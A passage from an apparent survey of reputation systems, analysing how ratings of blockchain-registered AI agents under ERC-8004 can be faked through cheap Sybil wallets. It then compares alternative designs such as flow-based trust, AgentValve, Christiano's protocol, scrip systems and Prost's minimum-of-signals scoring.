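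For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Only about a fifth of all agents had received any feedback.

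### What a feedback record contains

A feedback record consists of the agent's number, the address of the reviewer's wallet, a value and up to two tags. A wallet is an account that its owner controls with a secret key, and anyone can create as many as they like. The reviewer chooses the tags freely, such as "uptime" or "revenues", and can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. A reviewer can later mark a record as revoked, but it stays visible. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no revocations.

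The reputation registry prevents an agent's owner, and any operator the owner has authorised, from rating that agent, but any other wallet can rate it (Quicknode, 2026). An owner can get around this rule by creating a second wallet and sending it enough money to pay the fee for recording a rating.

In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, an agent that accepted a task gave the client permission to leave feedback. A later revision kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live has neither restriction. Requiring permission would not have stopped owners from praising their own agents through a second wallet, since they could grant that wallet permission, and the designers acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. But it would have kept strangers from posting complaints about agents they had never used. It would also have let owners refuse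 permission to clients who seemed likely to complain, so dropping the requirement helped honest reviewers somewhat.

### Averages of unlike things

The registry includes a function that averages an agent's feedback. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that this average must meet to be trustworthy. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile ratings must not be able to shift the average arbitrarily. Each rating must reflect a real interaction between reviewer and agent. Manipulating the average must cost more than it brings in. They found that the registry met none of these conditions.

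Reviewers used the value for different kinds of numbers. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, values tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or more, because some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100. All 957 records tagged "miner-vouch" on Base had the value 1, meaning yes. If an agent has two ratings of 90 out of 100 and somebody adds such a vouch, its average falls to 60.3, the same as if somebody had rated it 1 out of 100.

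Readers can average only the records with one tag, but the "review" example shows that reviewers may use different scales under the same tag. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* for developers suggests that sites convert star ratings to the 0–100 scale, so that one star counts as 20 and two stars as 40. This works as long as every site does it, but the registry also accepts unconverted ratings.

If the averages measured how good an agent was, an agent that operated on two blockchains should have had similar scores on both. Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the scores of 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base. Neither differs significantly from zero. The first comparison is a weak test because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate.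 The agents' owners also supplied the links between blockchains, and nobody checked them.

### The price of a better score

If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* changes the average to *τ*. For example, a single rating of 130 would raise the average of an agent with four ratings from 80 to 90. The registry allows this because it accepts any value up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The same formula gives the rating needed to lower a rival's average. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

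A reader can block this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. The owner then needs several ratings of 100. After *k* of them, the average is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*), and setting this equal to *τ* gives

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*), rounded up.

The agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median fee for recording one rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Four ratings on Base cost about one cent. The table gives the formula's results for other cases.

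| Starting point | Target | Ratings of 100 needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ratings, average 80 | 90 | 4 | $0.01 | $0.22 |
| 4 ratings, average 80 | 99 | 76 | $0.21 | $4.18 |
| 100 ratings, average 80 | 90 | 100 | $0.27 | $5.50 |
| 100 ratings, average 80 | 99 | 1,900 | $5.13 | $104.50 |

The cost of raising an agent's score with fake ratings grows in proportion to its number of genuine ratings and rises steeply as the target score approaches 100. But most agents have few genuine ratings to outweigh. On all three blockchains, a single rating of 100 would lift the median agent above 90. The Amazon seller in the earlier example spent $19.37 on a fake review, about 7,000 times the cost of a rating on Base, because the reviewer had to buy the product, which ERC-8004 doesn't require.

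Restricting the range does not protect a good agent either. On Base, 171 ratings of 0 would lower the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to just below 90, for a total of 46 cents. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, since an attacker then has to add more ratings than the agent already has. For this agent, that would take 1,553 false ratings and cost about $4.19. They also recommend limiting how much each reviewer can count, after finding that one wallet had rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker can get around that limit by opening more wallets, so they also propose making influence cost more as it grows, for example by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.

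It is less clear how much anybody gains from a high score. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues point out that $0.70 is 259 times the cost of a rating. But $0.70 is the agent's entire traced income, and a better score would bring in only part of that. The true sums are probably larger, because the researchers had to leave out payments to wallets that several agents shared and payments made through an escrow service. Even so, the incentive to cheat was small by the standards of Amazon or Taobao, and cheating was worthwhile, if at all, because it cost almost nothing.

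### Ratings without a purchase

Almost none of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked for a proof of payment or a reference to a task, and found neither in 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. Among Ethereum records with a linked file they could open, 95.4% had neither.

Genuine clients may not have bothered to attach proof, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid for anything through x402. This protocol lets a program pay for each request it sends to a website, usually in a digital token worth one dollar. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone this way, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

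This test counts a reviewer as a possible customer even if they paid only some other agent. It also misses customers who used a free service, paid by ordinary transfer or rated from a different wallet. The results show that readers cannot verify most ratings, but not that most ratings are false.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing where reviewers' wallets got their first funds. A new wallet is empty, so its owner needs a little currency to pay the first fee, and the blockchain records who sent it. The researchers followed each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if they had reviewed on different blockchains.

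| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with feedback left after removal | 1,312 (84.2%) | 954 (22.1%) | 3,770 (13.2%) |
| Median change in score after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The last row covers only agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, since the others have no score to compare. Another table in the same study gives changes of −7.0, +10.3 and +9.0. The direction of each change is the same in both versions, but the size of the change on Base is very different.

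On Ethereum, removing the flagged feedback lowered scores, as one would expect if owners had been praising their own agents. The effect was strongest for agents that a customer could hire, meaning those with a valid file and a listed service. Of the 253 such agents with ratings, 81% had flagged feedback. Among those that also had unflagged feedback, the median score fell by 15.9 points.

On BNB Smart Chain, scores rose without the flagged reviewers, who had given lower ratings than the others. Their ratings don't look like an attack on competitors. One group of 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, almost three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. The score was 70 in 73% of these records, and the most common pair of tags was "personality" and "fragment". Someone who wanted to ruin an agent could have given it 0 for the same fee. The records look more like the output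 of a program that fills in a template, and they lowered averages only because the few other reviewers gave higher scores. Mixed scales could also lower averages by accident, for example when a reviewer records 1 for "yes" and others score out of 100.

Flagged feedback suggests that the same person controlled several wallets, but it does not show that person's motive. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a file describing them, so a customer could hardly have hired them because of their scores. Yet 98.5% of these agents had flagged feedback, slightly more than the 94.4% among agents with a listed service. Xiong and colleagues describe the pattern as automated seeding of reputations. One possible motive is resale. An identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback is attached to the agent's number, so a stock of well-rated identities might one day be worth something.

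### Could the flagged reviewers be strangers?

Two people who have never met can have the same first funder. If both buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the blockchain shows one exchange wallet funding both. The same happens when an app creates a wallet for each new user and adds a few cents to cover fees.

Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because these often serve many unrelated people. The same reasoning applies to exchanges, but exchanges usually pay from ordinary wallets, and the researchers describe no step that removes them. They are more careful about shared sources elsewhere in the study, where they warn that platforms do not necessarily operate the agents they register. They found that an account linked to a platform called Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of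 them to different addresses. A platform might also fund reviewers it does not control.

In an appendix, the researchers look at what the flagged groups did, which is a better test. Customers of the same exchange should rate different agents at different times and give different scores. The researchers measured how often each group rated the same agents again and how much its scores and tags varied, and they report one case from each blockchain. On Ethereum, nine wallets wrote 90 records about only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets rated each agent they chose about eight times on average and wrote 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. It is very unlikely that any of these groups consisted of strangers.

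But these three groups were picked as illustrations, and the appendix does not report how many of the other flagged reviewers behaved this way. The Base group received its money through a smart contract. The researchers found the person behind it only by tracing the funding transactions, and their flagging rule would have excluded the group. The method can therefore miss obvious Sybil attacks as well as flag innocent reviewers.

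The payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 records included a proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same rate as among records without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment means little, since nobody verifies it. But they also report that 669 of the 770 records contain a code matching a real payment, nearly all of them through one escrow service. Since only 57 of the 770 were unflagged, at least 612 flagged records cite a real payment. The reviewers may have copied the codes from other people's payments, or paid their own agents and lost only the fees. They may also have been genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder, in which case the method mislabelled them.

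Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, sometimes describe the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate" campaigns. This is more accurate than the abstract of the original study, which attributes coordinated Sybil behaviour to them.

The evidence on BNB Smart Chain depends less on the flags, because only 76 wallets wrote all 29,444 records there. Counting wallets is a poor test of Kash, Friedman and Halpern's argument, however. If one person controls the 20 wallets that wrote three quarters of the feedback, there could be very few bad users, as designers of reputation systems assume, and they could still determine most of the scores. These figures are also weak evidence on whether a trick spreads as people hear of it, because ERC-8004's designers had published the weakness along with the standard.

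### Scores left to the reader

The designers never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. In Ethereum's revision of the standard, they warned that averaging feedback without choosing the reviewers invites spam and Sybil attacks. They saw their contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers and to do any complicated scoring outside the blockchain. In the live version, a reader who asks for an average must supply a list of reviewers to include. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team before publishing and revised the study in response to its comments.

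ERC-8004 does not have to produce a global reputation score, as its designers say. Two readers with different lists of reviewers will get different averages for the same agent, and a false rating has no effect on a reader who leaves its author off the list. However, the list is difficult to draw up. A reader can also meet the requirement for a list by looking up everyone who has rated an agent and submitting all their addresses, which brings back the unfiltered average.

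Most agents have too little feedback for a careful reader to filter. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95.2% of agents had no reviewers and another 4.3% had exactly one. Someone who trusted 50 reviewers would find that nearly every agent they looked up had no feedback from any of the 50. EigenTrust handles this by passing trust from one peer to the next, but it needs pre-trusted peers to start from, and ERC-8004 has none.

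Services that score reviewers could fill the gap, but Xiong and colleagues wrote that this layer did not yet exist. One project, Helixa, ignored the registry's average and calculated its own score out of 100 for agents on Base. A service that scores reviewers would have to work out which ones are honest from the same records, which cost little to create, or find better evidence elsewhere.

OB-David also found that agents seldom rated one another. Most of the feedback came from ordinary wallets, which he takes to belong mostly to people. AI agents can operate ordinary wallets too, so their share of the feedback may be higher than it looks. He concluded that ERC-8004 was working as a register of identities, but not yet as a network in which agents assess each other. In replies to his post, other developers suggested that agents might be dealing with one another outside the blockchain, leaving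 few traces on it. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation and added that Ethereum's high fees make it a poor place to look for such activity.

Some measurements published since launch do not rely on tracing funds. RNWY, a company that publishes its own trust scores and so has an interest in showing that others are weak, reported in February 2026 that one agent on Base had 1,511 ratings averaging 100, all from wallets that had never made another transaction. This may well be the agent with 1,552 ratings that Xiong and colleagues later used to show how one extreme value can destroy a long record, an example in which they called the agent's ratings honest. At Base's median fee, 1,511 ratings cost about $4, plus the cost of funding the wallets.

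The records have since multiplied. Zhang and colleagues put the number of agents registered on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October. At the start of December, ASPERN's *rating changes*, on a website that tracks the market for software agents, showed a live count of about 2.36 million ERC-8004 registrations. It also showed 911,582 agent ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, an average of roughly 31,000 each. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92% had only one reviewer.

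Prolific reviewers may be honest. A monitoring service that checks every hour whether agents are online would quickly write thousands of records. Feedback from many clients could also appear under one address. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer said this could happen at his company because its payments go through a licensed custodian, which signs them with its own key. But a score from one reviewer is only that reviewer's opinion, however many ratings it contains. Averaging the ratings or taking their median does not help a reader who knows nothing about the reviewer.

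Developers have begun to build remedies on top of the standard. One contributor to the same discussion noted that an owner can invent clients to praise an agent, and proposed that agents deposit money that they would lose for bad work. Zhang and colleagues would limit how much a client can lose to agents it has no good reason to trust. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reported that Ethereum's repository of standards added two more drafts for AI agents in October. One covers how groups of agents make decisions, and the other covers how agents list themselves so others can find them. Neither covers who may leave a rating or what proof a rating needs.

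## Designs that drop the single score or the sorting of users

A reader of ERC-8004's records can ignore reviewers she does not trust, but she first has to work out whom to trust. Personalised trust starts from an observer's own dealings to score other users, so two observers can score the same user differently. Cheng and Friedman proved that symmetric formulas cannot resist false identities, but their proof does not apply to personalised scores, because the formula treats the observer differently from everyone else.

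### Fake identities behind a narrow link

Feldman and colleagues based a personalised score on maximum flow, a calculation from network theory. It works as if pipes connected the users. The width of the pipe from one user to another is the amount of service the second reports having received from the first. The maximum flow from one user to another is the most that could run between them through all the pipes at once without exceeding any pipe's width.

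Suppose Ann has received 20 files from Ben, and Ben has received 5 from Dan, who has never sent Ann anything. The flow from Dan to Ann is at most 5, because it has to pass through the link from Dan to Ben. Ann has also sent Dan 10 files. Ann's score for Dan is the flow from him to her divided by the flow from her to him, capped at 1. Here the score is 5/10, so Ann's software grants about half of his requests.

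Dan now creates fifty accounts that each claim to have received 100 files from him. A simple count of uploads would credit him with 5,005 files, but the flow from Dan to Ann stays at 5 because the false claims add pipes only on Dan's side of his link to Ben. Passing trust around among his accounts can help Dan under EigenTrust, but here it adds nothing to what reaches Ann.

The score therefore doesn't depend on honest raters outnumbering dishonest ones. In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, colluders credited one another with 100 services every time they met. Cooperation failed at every population size when users relied on a single shared record, but it survived with the flow-based score even when a third of the population colluded. If two users disagree about whether a service took place, the observer's software accepts the account of whichever user is closer to the observer in the network.

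In the worst case, doubling the number of users multiplies the work of the calculation by eight. Feldman and colleagues limited the average work per calculation, so their program sometimes finds no flow where one exists, and cooperation declined as the population grew. Cooperation still held up in larger populations than it did when users relied only on their own past dealings. Traupman saw no evidence that the shortcut would work for networks the size of the web.

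The width of Dan's link also limits what each of his identities can take, but not their total. Suppose Dan reports having received 100 files from each of fifty new accounts. Each account then has a flow of 5 to Ann through Dan and Ben. Because it has taken nothing from her, it can take 5 files before its score falls below 1. Dan can collect 250 files in return for the 5 he once sent to Ben. Feldman and colleagues call a provider who vouches for others in this way a mole, and expect moles to get tired of using up their own credit on other people's downloads. That may be true when the accounts belong to other people, but not when the mole runs them all.

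### Friends of friends on Maze

Lian and colleagues designed a method that needs fewer computing resources, multi-level tit-for-tat, for Maze, where some colluders had kept high scores under EigenTrust. An uploader first serves people he has downloaded from, then people they have downloaded from, and then everyone else in order of EigenTrust score. Within each of the first two groups, people with stronger connections to the uploader go first. If half of Ben's downloads come from Kate and a tenth of Kate's come from Leo, Leo's connection to Ben through Kate has a strength of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

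Adding further tiers would bring everyone's ranking closer to the single EigenTrust ranking, so the number of tiers determines how personal the scores are. One tier is too few because, in a simulation based on a month of Maze logs, uploaders had direct experience of the people they served for only about 3% of the traffic. Two tiers covered about 60%. These figures are rough because the simulation included only the most popular 0.84% of files, which made up 88% of the traffic, and assumed that every copy was always available.

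Lian and colleagues then checked how the method would have treated known colluders over the next two weeks. Cindy, who had colluded with one partner, asked nine users for files. Seven would have placed her about as far back in their queues as EigenTrust did, and two would have placed her further back. Ingrid, who used spam accounts, asked seven users. Five would have treated her as EigenTrust did, one would have treated her more harshly, and one, who had downloaded 29 MB from her, would have treated her more leniently.

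The method also helps users like Wayne, who supplied his own campus. Students who had downloaded from him would serve him first, however low his EigenTrust score. But Larry would keep part of his undeserved advantage. Ted had downloaded 734 KB from him, so Larry would be in the second tier for everyone who had ever downloaded from Ted, ahead of complete strangers. Under maximum flow, that link would be worth at most 734 KB to him.

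Lian and colleagues did not prove a limit on how much an attacker could gain, and about 40% of the traffic would still depend on EigenTrust. But the method is practical. Maze's server could compute the rankings in about two hours, or users could compute them themselves by exchanging roughly 1 MB of records a day.

### Rating sellers by who else pays them

Recent proposals for markets where AI agents buy services from one another have returned to maximum flow. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), published in November by researchers at the payments company Circle, rates sellers from payments alone, because buyers rarely leave ratings and anyone can fake them cheaply. Its data cover 66 million payments made through the x402 protocol over 157 days, totaling $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

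Anduin finds other buyers who use the same sellers as the buyer asking for advice, then checks where else they spend money. Suppose a buyer has paid a known seller $4, and two other customers have each paid both that seller and an unfamiliar one. The first paid $8 to each seller, and the second paid $1 to each. The plain flow from the buyer to the unfamiliar seller is 4, limited by the buyer's own $4. A second version of the score calculates the flow through each of the two customers separately and adds the results, giving 4 + 1 = 5. A third version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of such customers and lets them share the total, giving 8.

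A fraudster can't raise any of the three scores just by moving money between his own accounts, because his fake customers first have to pay sellers whom the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that if he spends *m* dollars with those sellers, his score is at most *m*, however many identities he creates.

To test the scores, they took 813 buyers who later paid a seller for the first time and checked whether each method had ranked that seller first. They also calculated how much a fraudster would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331 in 90 days.

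| How the method scores a seller | Buyer's next new seller ranked first | Cost of ranking first for every buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's sellers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Flows added up | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Flow with shared capacity | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The plain flow is hard to manipulate but not very useful, because it gave several sellers the same score for 78% of buyers. The shared-capacity version predicts almost as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting all of a seller's customers looks hard to manipulate in the table only because one seller had an enormous number of customers, but getting into the top 25 under that method costs $310.

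The costs may overstate what a fraudster would lose. They include every dollar spent with honest sellers, but the fraudster receives services in return and may be able to use or resell them.

The two more accurate versions also depend heavily on the assumption that the fraudster controls none of the buyer's existing sellers. Suppose one of his shops once sold the buyer something for 5 cents. He can create 100 fake customers who each pay 5 cents to that shop and 5 cents to another shop he wants to promote. He gets all the money back except about $3.40 in fees, at about 1.7 cents for each of the 200 payments. Both versions now give the promoted shop a score of 100 × $0.05 = $5, and each additional fake customer raises it, while the plain flow stays at 5 cents.

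Anduin drops the single score and doesn't rely on raters, but its only evidence is where buyers spend money, so a disappointed customer's payment counts as much as a satisfied one's. Most buyers also have too short a history. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the 30 days after the history ended. Anduin can't calculate anything for first-time buyers.

### Capping the loss instead of rating the seller

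Zhang and colleagues' system, AgentValve, addresses the problem of Dan's fifty accounts using the same 5 files of credit in turn. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, measured in money. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, and the system then reserves that trust. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller with a value equal to the price. If the buyer gives a neutral answer or none, the system releases the trust without adding a link. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

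AgentValve limits losses without deciding who is good or bad. If honest agents have extended $10 of trust to a fraudster along each of two links, and he creates four fake agents and gives each $1,000 of trust, honest agents can still lose no more than $20 to all five identities together. The limit also holds against sellers who change their behaviour. A seller who earns $50 of trust by pleasing customers on ten $5 jobs can then take at most $50 and disappear.

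Newcomers can buy trust from designated honest agents, called TrustRoots, for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A fraudster who pays $10 for $10 of trust gains nothing by stealing $10. But this limit on fraud depends on the honesty of the TrustRoots, which are again pre-trusted peers. It also depends on buyers complaining in time, because otherwise the same trust becomes available for another payment.

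A malicious buyer can also pay an honest seller and then complain falsely, which destroys trust between honest agents on the path between buyer and seller. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the number of links in a path. With a cap of four links, each dollar an attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. Authorising a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. That would be reasonable for a $20 purchase, but the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent, so authorising it would cost 4 to 21 times the payment itself.

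### A guarantee for every honest group

Christiano wanted honest users to do nearly as well as if they had known from the start who the other honest users were, a more ambitious goal than limiting losses.

In his model, two randomly chosen users meet in each round and interact only if both agree. Each learns their own gain or loss but not what the other did. In one example, Alice can do Bob a favour. She loses 1 by doing it, and Bob gains 1.5 on average, but his actual gain is either 0 or 2. If Bob reports 0, other users can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

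Let *N* be the number of users, *T* the number of rounds and *ρ* the largest possible gain or loss. Take any group *H* whose members all follow the protocol, and let OPT(*H*) be what they would have earned by always dealing with one another and never with outsiders. Christiano proved that the expected total payoff of the group is at least

OPT(*H*) − constant × *ρ* × ∛(*NT*²)

however the other users behave and however many of them there are. The guarantee holds for every such group at the same time. On a film site, horror fans and parents of small children can each do nearly as well as if they had chosen the best films for their own group in advance. A single average rating might suit neither.

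The shortfall per round shrinks slowly, halving when the number of rounds grows eightfold. In the favour example, suppose half of the users are honest and the constant is 1. After *k* rounds per user, the honest users could have gained 0.25*k* each, while the possible shortfall is 4*k*^(2/3). The guaranteed gain becomes positive only after 4,096 rounds per user, or 64 million if a tenth of the users are honest. Users may do much better than this worst case, but Christiano also proved that every protocol must sometimes leave honest users with a shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because it takes that long to tell who is dishonest.

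The protocol keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users will interact, which starts at 1 for every pair. After each round, a learning algorithm sets how much to "join" or "cut" each pair. If a pair's probability is 0.8, a join of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap to 1, giving 0.82, and a cut of 0.1 lowers the probability by a tenth, giving 0.72.

No honest group can do much worse than it would on its own. If one did, joining every pair inside the group and cutting every pair with one member outside would help a great deal. But the algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have done much better than the ones it made. The argument covers all groups at once because the algorithm doesn't need to know who is in the group. It does need the table to change slowly, which is why the shortfall grows faster than the square root.

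Christiano thus drops both the single score and the assumption that bad users are few, but he still assumes that good users follow the protocol. He says that the protocol is not incentive-compatible for honest users, meaning that one of them might gain by departing from it. A rational user who would rather receive favours than return them has no reason to join the honest group, although the group has some protection from such a user.

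The protocol also relies on a central planner and verifiable identities. Each false identity increases *N* and therefore the possible loss. The protocol only approves or rejects proposed interactions, so if a hundred shops sell the same kettle, it can screen out the bad shops but doesn't identify the best one.

The argument is simplest when both users benefit equally from an interaction. For one-sided favours, Christiano needed a record of who owes whom. He first tried ordinary credits, but found that manipulators could break many such systems by hoarding credits until honest users ran out and could no longer trade. He then made each credit more valuable to a user who has few left, so that falling from 10 to 9 counts as much as falling from 100 to 90. A balance can approach zero but never reach it, so running out of credits never forces honest users to stop trading.

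### Paying for service with scrip

Kash and colleagues propose replacing reputation with scrip systems that use ordinary credits. In their model, someone who wants a file pays one dollar of scrip to whoever supplies it. The designers describe users by type rather than classifying them as good or bad. A user's type consists of the cost of serving, the benefit of being served, how often the user wants service and can provide it, the user's patience, and the user's likelihood of being picked from among the volunteers.

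Such users do best by volunteering to serve whenever they have fewer than a certain number of dollars. Suppose a user loses 1 unit of utility by serving and gains 2 by being served. She wants one file a month, values benefits 10% less for each month she has to wait, and for simplicity earns nothing else in the meantime. Her first dollar will buy next month's file, which is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.80 to her now. The sixth will buy a file six months from now, worth 1.06, which is still more than the 1 she loses by earning it. The seventh is worth only 0.96, so she should work until she has six dollars. In the full model she can also earn while she waits, so she needs each extra dollar later and stops at a lower balance.

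If all users follow rules of this kind, the distribution of money stabilizes. Each user then has steady chances of earning and spending, and her best response is again a threshold. If others raise their thresholds, more people volunteer and each gets less work, so she should raise hers too. Kash and colleagues used this property to find an equilibrium. They start with everybody always willing to work, calculate each user's best response, and repeat until the thresholds stop falling. With enough sufficiently patient users, the final thresholds are above zero, and nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy.

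There is always another equilibrium in which nobody works, because a dollar is useless if nobody will serve for it.

The formula also shows how much the amount of money matters. Suppose all users are alike and stop working at five dollars.

| Average dollars per user | Users who have no money | Users who won't work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 2% | 48% |

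Kash and colleagues simulated the case with an average of two dollars. With 5,000 users, the distribution stayed very close to the predicted one for a million rounds.

### Crashes, hoarders and extra identities

Kash and colleagues show in their companion paper that issuing more money helps only up to a point, although the table suggests issuing as much as possible, since users with no money can't ask for anything. As money becomes easier to earn, users lower their thresholds. Beyond a critical amount the system crashes, and nobody is willing to work. The system performs best just below that amount, where it is also most fragile.

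They illustrate this with a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington, where parents paid one another in coupons worth half an hour each. At first there were too few coupons. Couples stayed home to save them, which left others few chances to earn any. The cooperative issued more, and couples began to go out again. Eventually most couples had plenty of coupons and little reason to babysit, so those who wanted an evening out couldn't find a sitter.

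Some users of a scrip system have unusual motives. Altruists, who serve for free, have the same effect as extra money, which brings the system closer to a crash. Hoarders, who collect scrip for its own sake, have the same effect as removing money. A designer can offset either group by changing the money supply or the price of a service, but has to estimate how many of each there are.

Scrip deals with whitewashing because newcomers can start with no money, so nobody gains by leaving and rejoining. Newcomers also get back the value of their first work when they spend what they earned, which makes scrip easier on them than the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. But a person with nothing to offer can never receive anything.

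False identities still help a user who starts with nothing, because each one is another chance to be picked for work. If ten people volunteer, each has a 10% chance. If one of them enters under five names, that person's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. The first few extra identities help most, since a user who almost never runs out of money gains little from more work. Kash and colleagues conclude that a moderate cost for each identity would keep the number of false identities small. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) had warned that ignoring false identities and collusion could significantly degrade a scrip system.

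A few false identities can leave everyone better off, as a little extra money can, but they can also cause a crash. Collusion is mostly helpful when prices are fixed. Group members who share their money can ask for service as long as any of them has a dollar. They also work less, which leaves more work for others. Kash and colleagues suggest that loans could bring the same benefit to everyone. But if suppliers could set their own prices, the few who held a rare file could form a cartel.

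### What payment cannot tell a buyer

Scrip would have stopped the colluding pairs and spam accounts on Maze. A payment only moves money from one user to another, so someone who uses a second account to buy from the first ends up with the same total, and newcomers have nothing to spend.

Scrip would not have stopped the users who disguised their files as popular new ones to attract downloads. In the model, every completed service is worth the same to the person who receives it, and the requester can't choose who provides it, so a bogus film would earn its uploader a dollar, just as a genuine one would. Kash and colleagues allow some suppliers to be more popular than others, but not to provide better service.

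Payment gives people a reason to provide a service, but not to provide it well unless someone checks the result before paying. eBay's buyers paid with real money and still needed a reputation system. Scrip therefore replaces one function of a reputation score, getting people to contribute. It works best where software can check the service, such as by confirming that a storage provider still holds a file. Where only the customer can judge the service, as with a translation or a hotel room, new customers still need a way to learn which providers are good.

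### Taking the lowest of several signals

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, keeps a public score but does not sort users into good and bad. He asks when any account, honest or not, would gain from manipulation. He proposes measuring several things about each user and publishing the lowest result, with the measurements chosen so that a trick that raises one lowers another. He borrows the idea from medicine, where doctors combine drugs so that if a virus resists one, the others still work against it.

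Suppose a site gives researchers two scores, one for praise from their own circle and one for support from other fields. A researcher has 40 on the first and 60 on the second. Each round of mutual praise among friends takes no effort, raises the first score by 3 and lowers the second by 1.

| Rounds of mutual praise | Own circle | Other fields | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
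| 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The average goes up with every round. The lowest score peaks at 55 and then falls, so the researcher can gain at most 15 points. If both scores had started at 50, mutual praise would have reduced the lowest score starting in the first round.

Prost proved a general version of this for cases where each trick has a constant effect and a constant cost. If some combination of tricks raises every measurement by more than it costs, the gain from cheating has no limit. Otherwise, the gain is no larger than the gap between the user's highest and lowest honest scores. This limit holds exactly when there are weights for the measurements such that no trick raises the weighted total by more than its cost. Here, weights of one quarter and three quarters work, because 3 × ¼ − 1 × ¾ = 0. The designer doesn't have to know the weights, since taking the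 lowest score limits the gain whenever such weights exist.

However, taking the lowest score cannot create that protection. Suppose researchers can also buy support from other fields, with each purchase raising the second score by 1. If this is free, they can combine it with mutual praise and raise both scores as far as they like. Raising both by 3 points takes one round of mutual praise and four purchases, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once each purchase costs at least 0.75 points.

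Prost's result also shows that the temptation to cheat is strongest for users held back by one weak score that is easy to fake. He points out that these users are not necessarily dishonest. In his simulations, newcomers were the most exposed to this temptation, followed by researchers in narrow fields.

A designer has to estimate how every trick affects every measurement, and users will invent new tricks. Chance errors also hurt honest users more when only the lowest score counts. If each of ten independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest users, about 40% of them will fail at least one.

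Prost specifies a complete system on these principles, MagMell, for ranking scientific papers and their authors, but he has not implemented it and has tested the design only on synthetic data. An early version ranked honest accounts largely by noise, and most of them would have gained by starting again under a new name. After eight corrections, networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of machine-written papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. The ranking of honest accounts matched the quality of their work less closely as a result.

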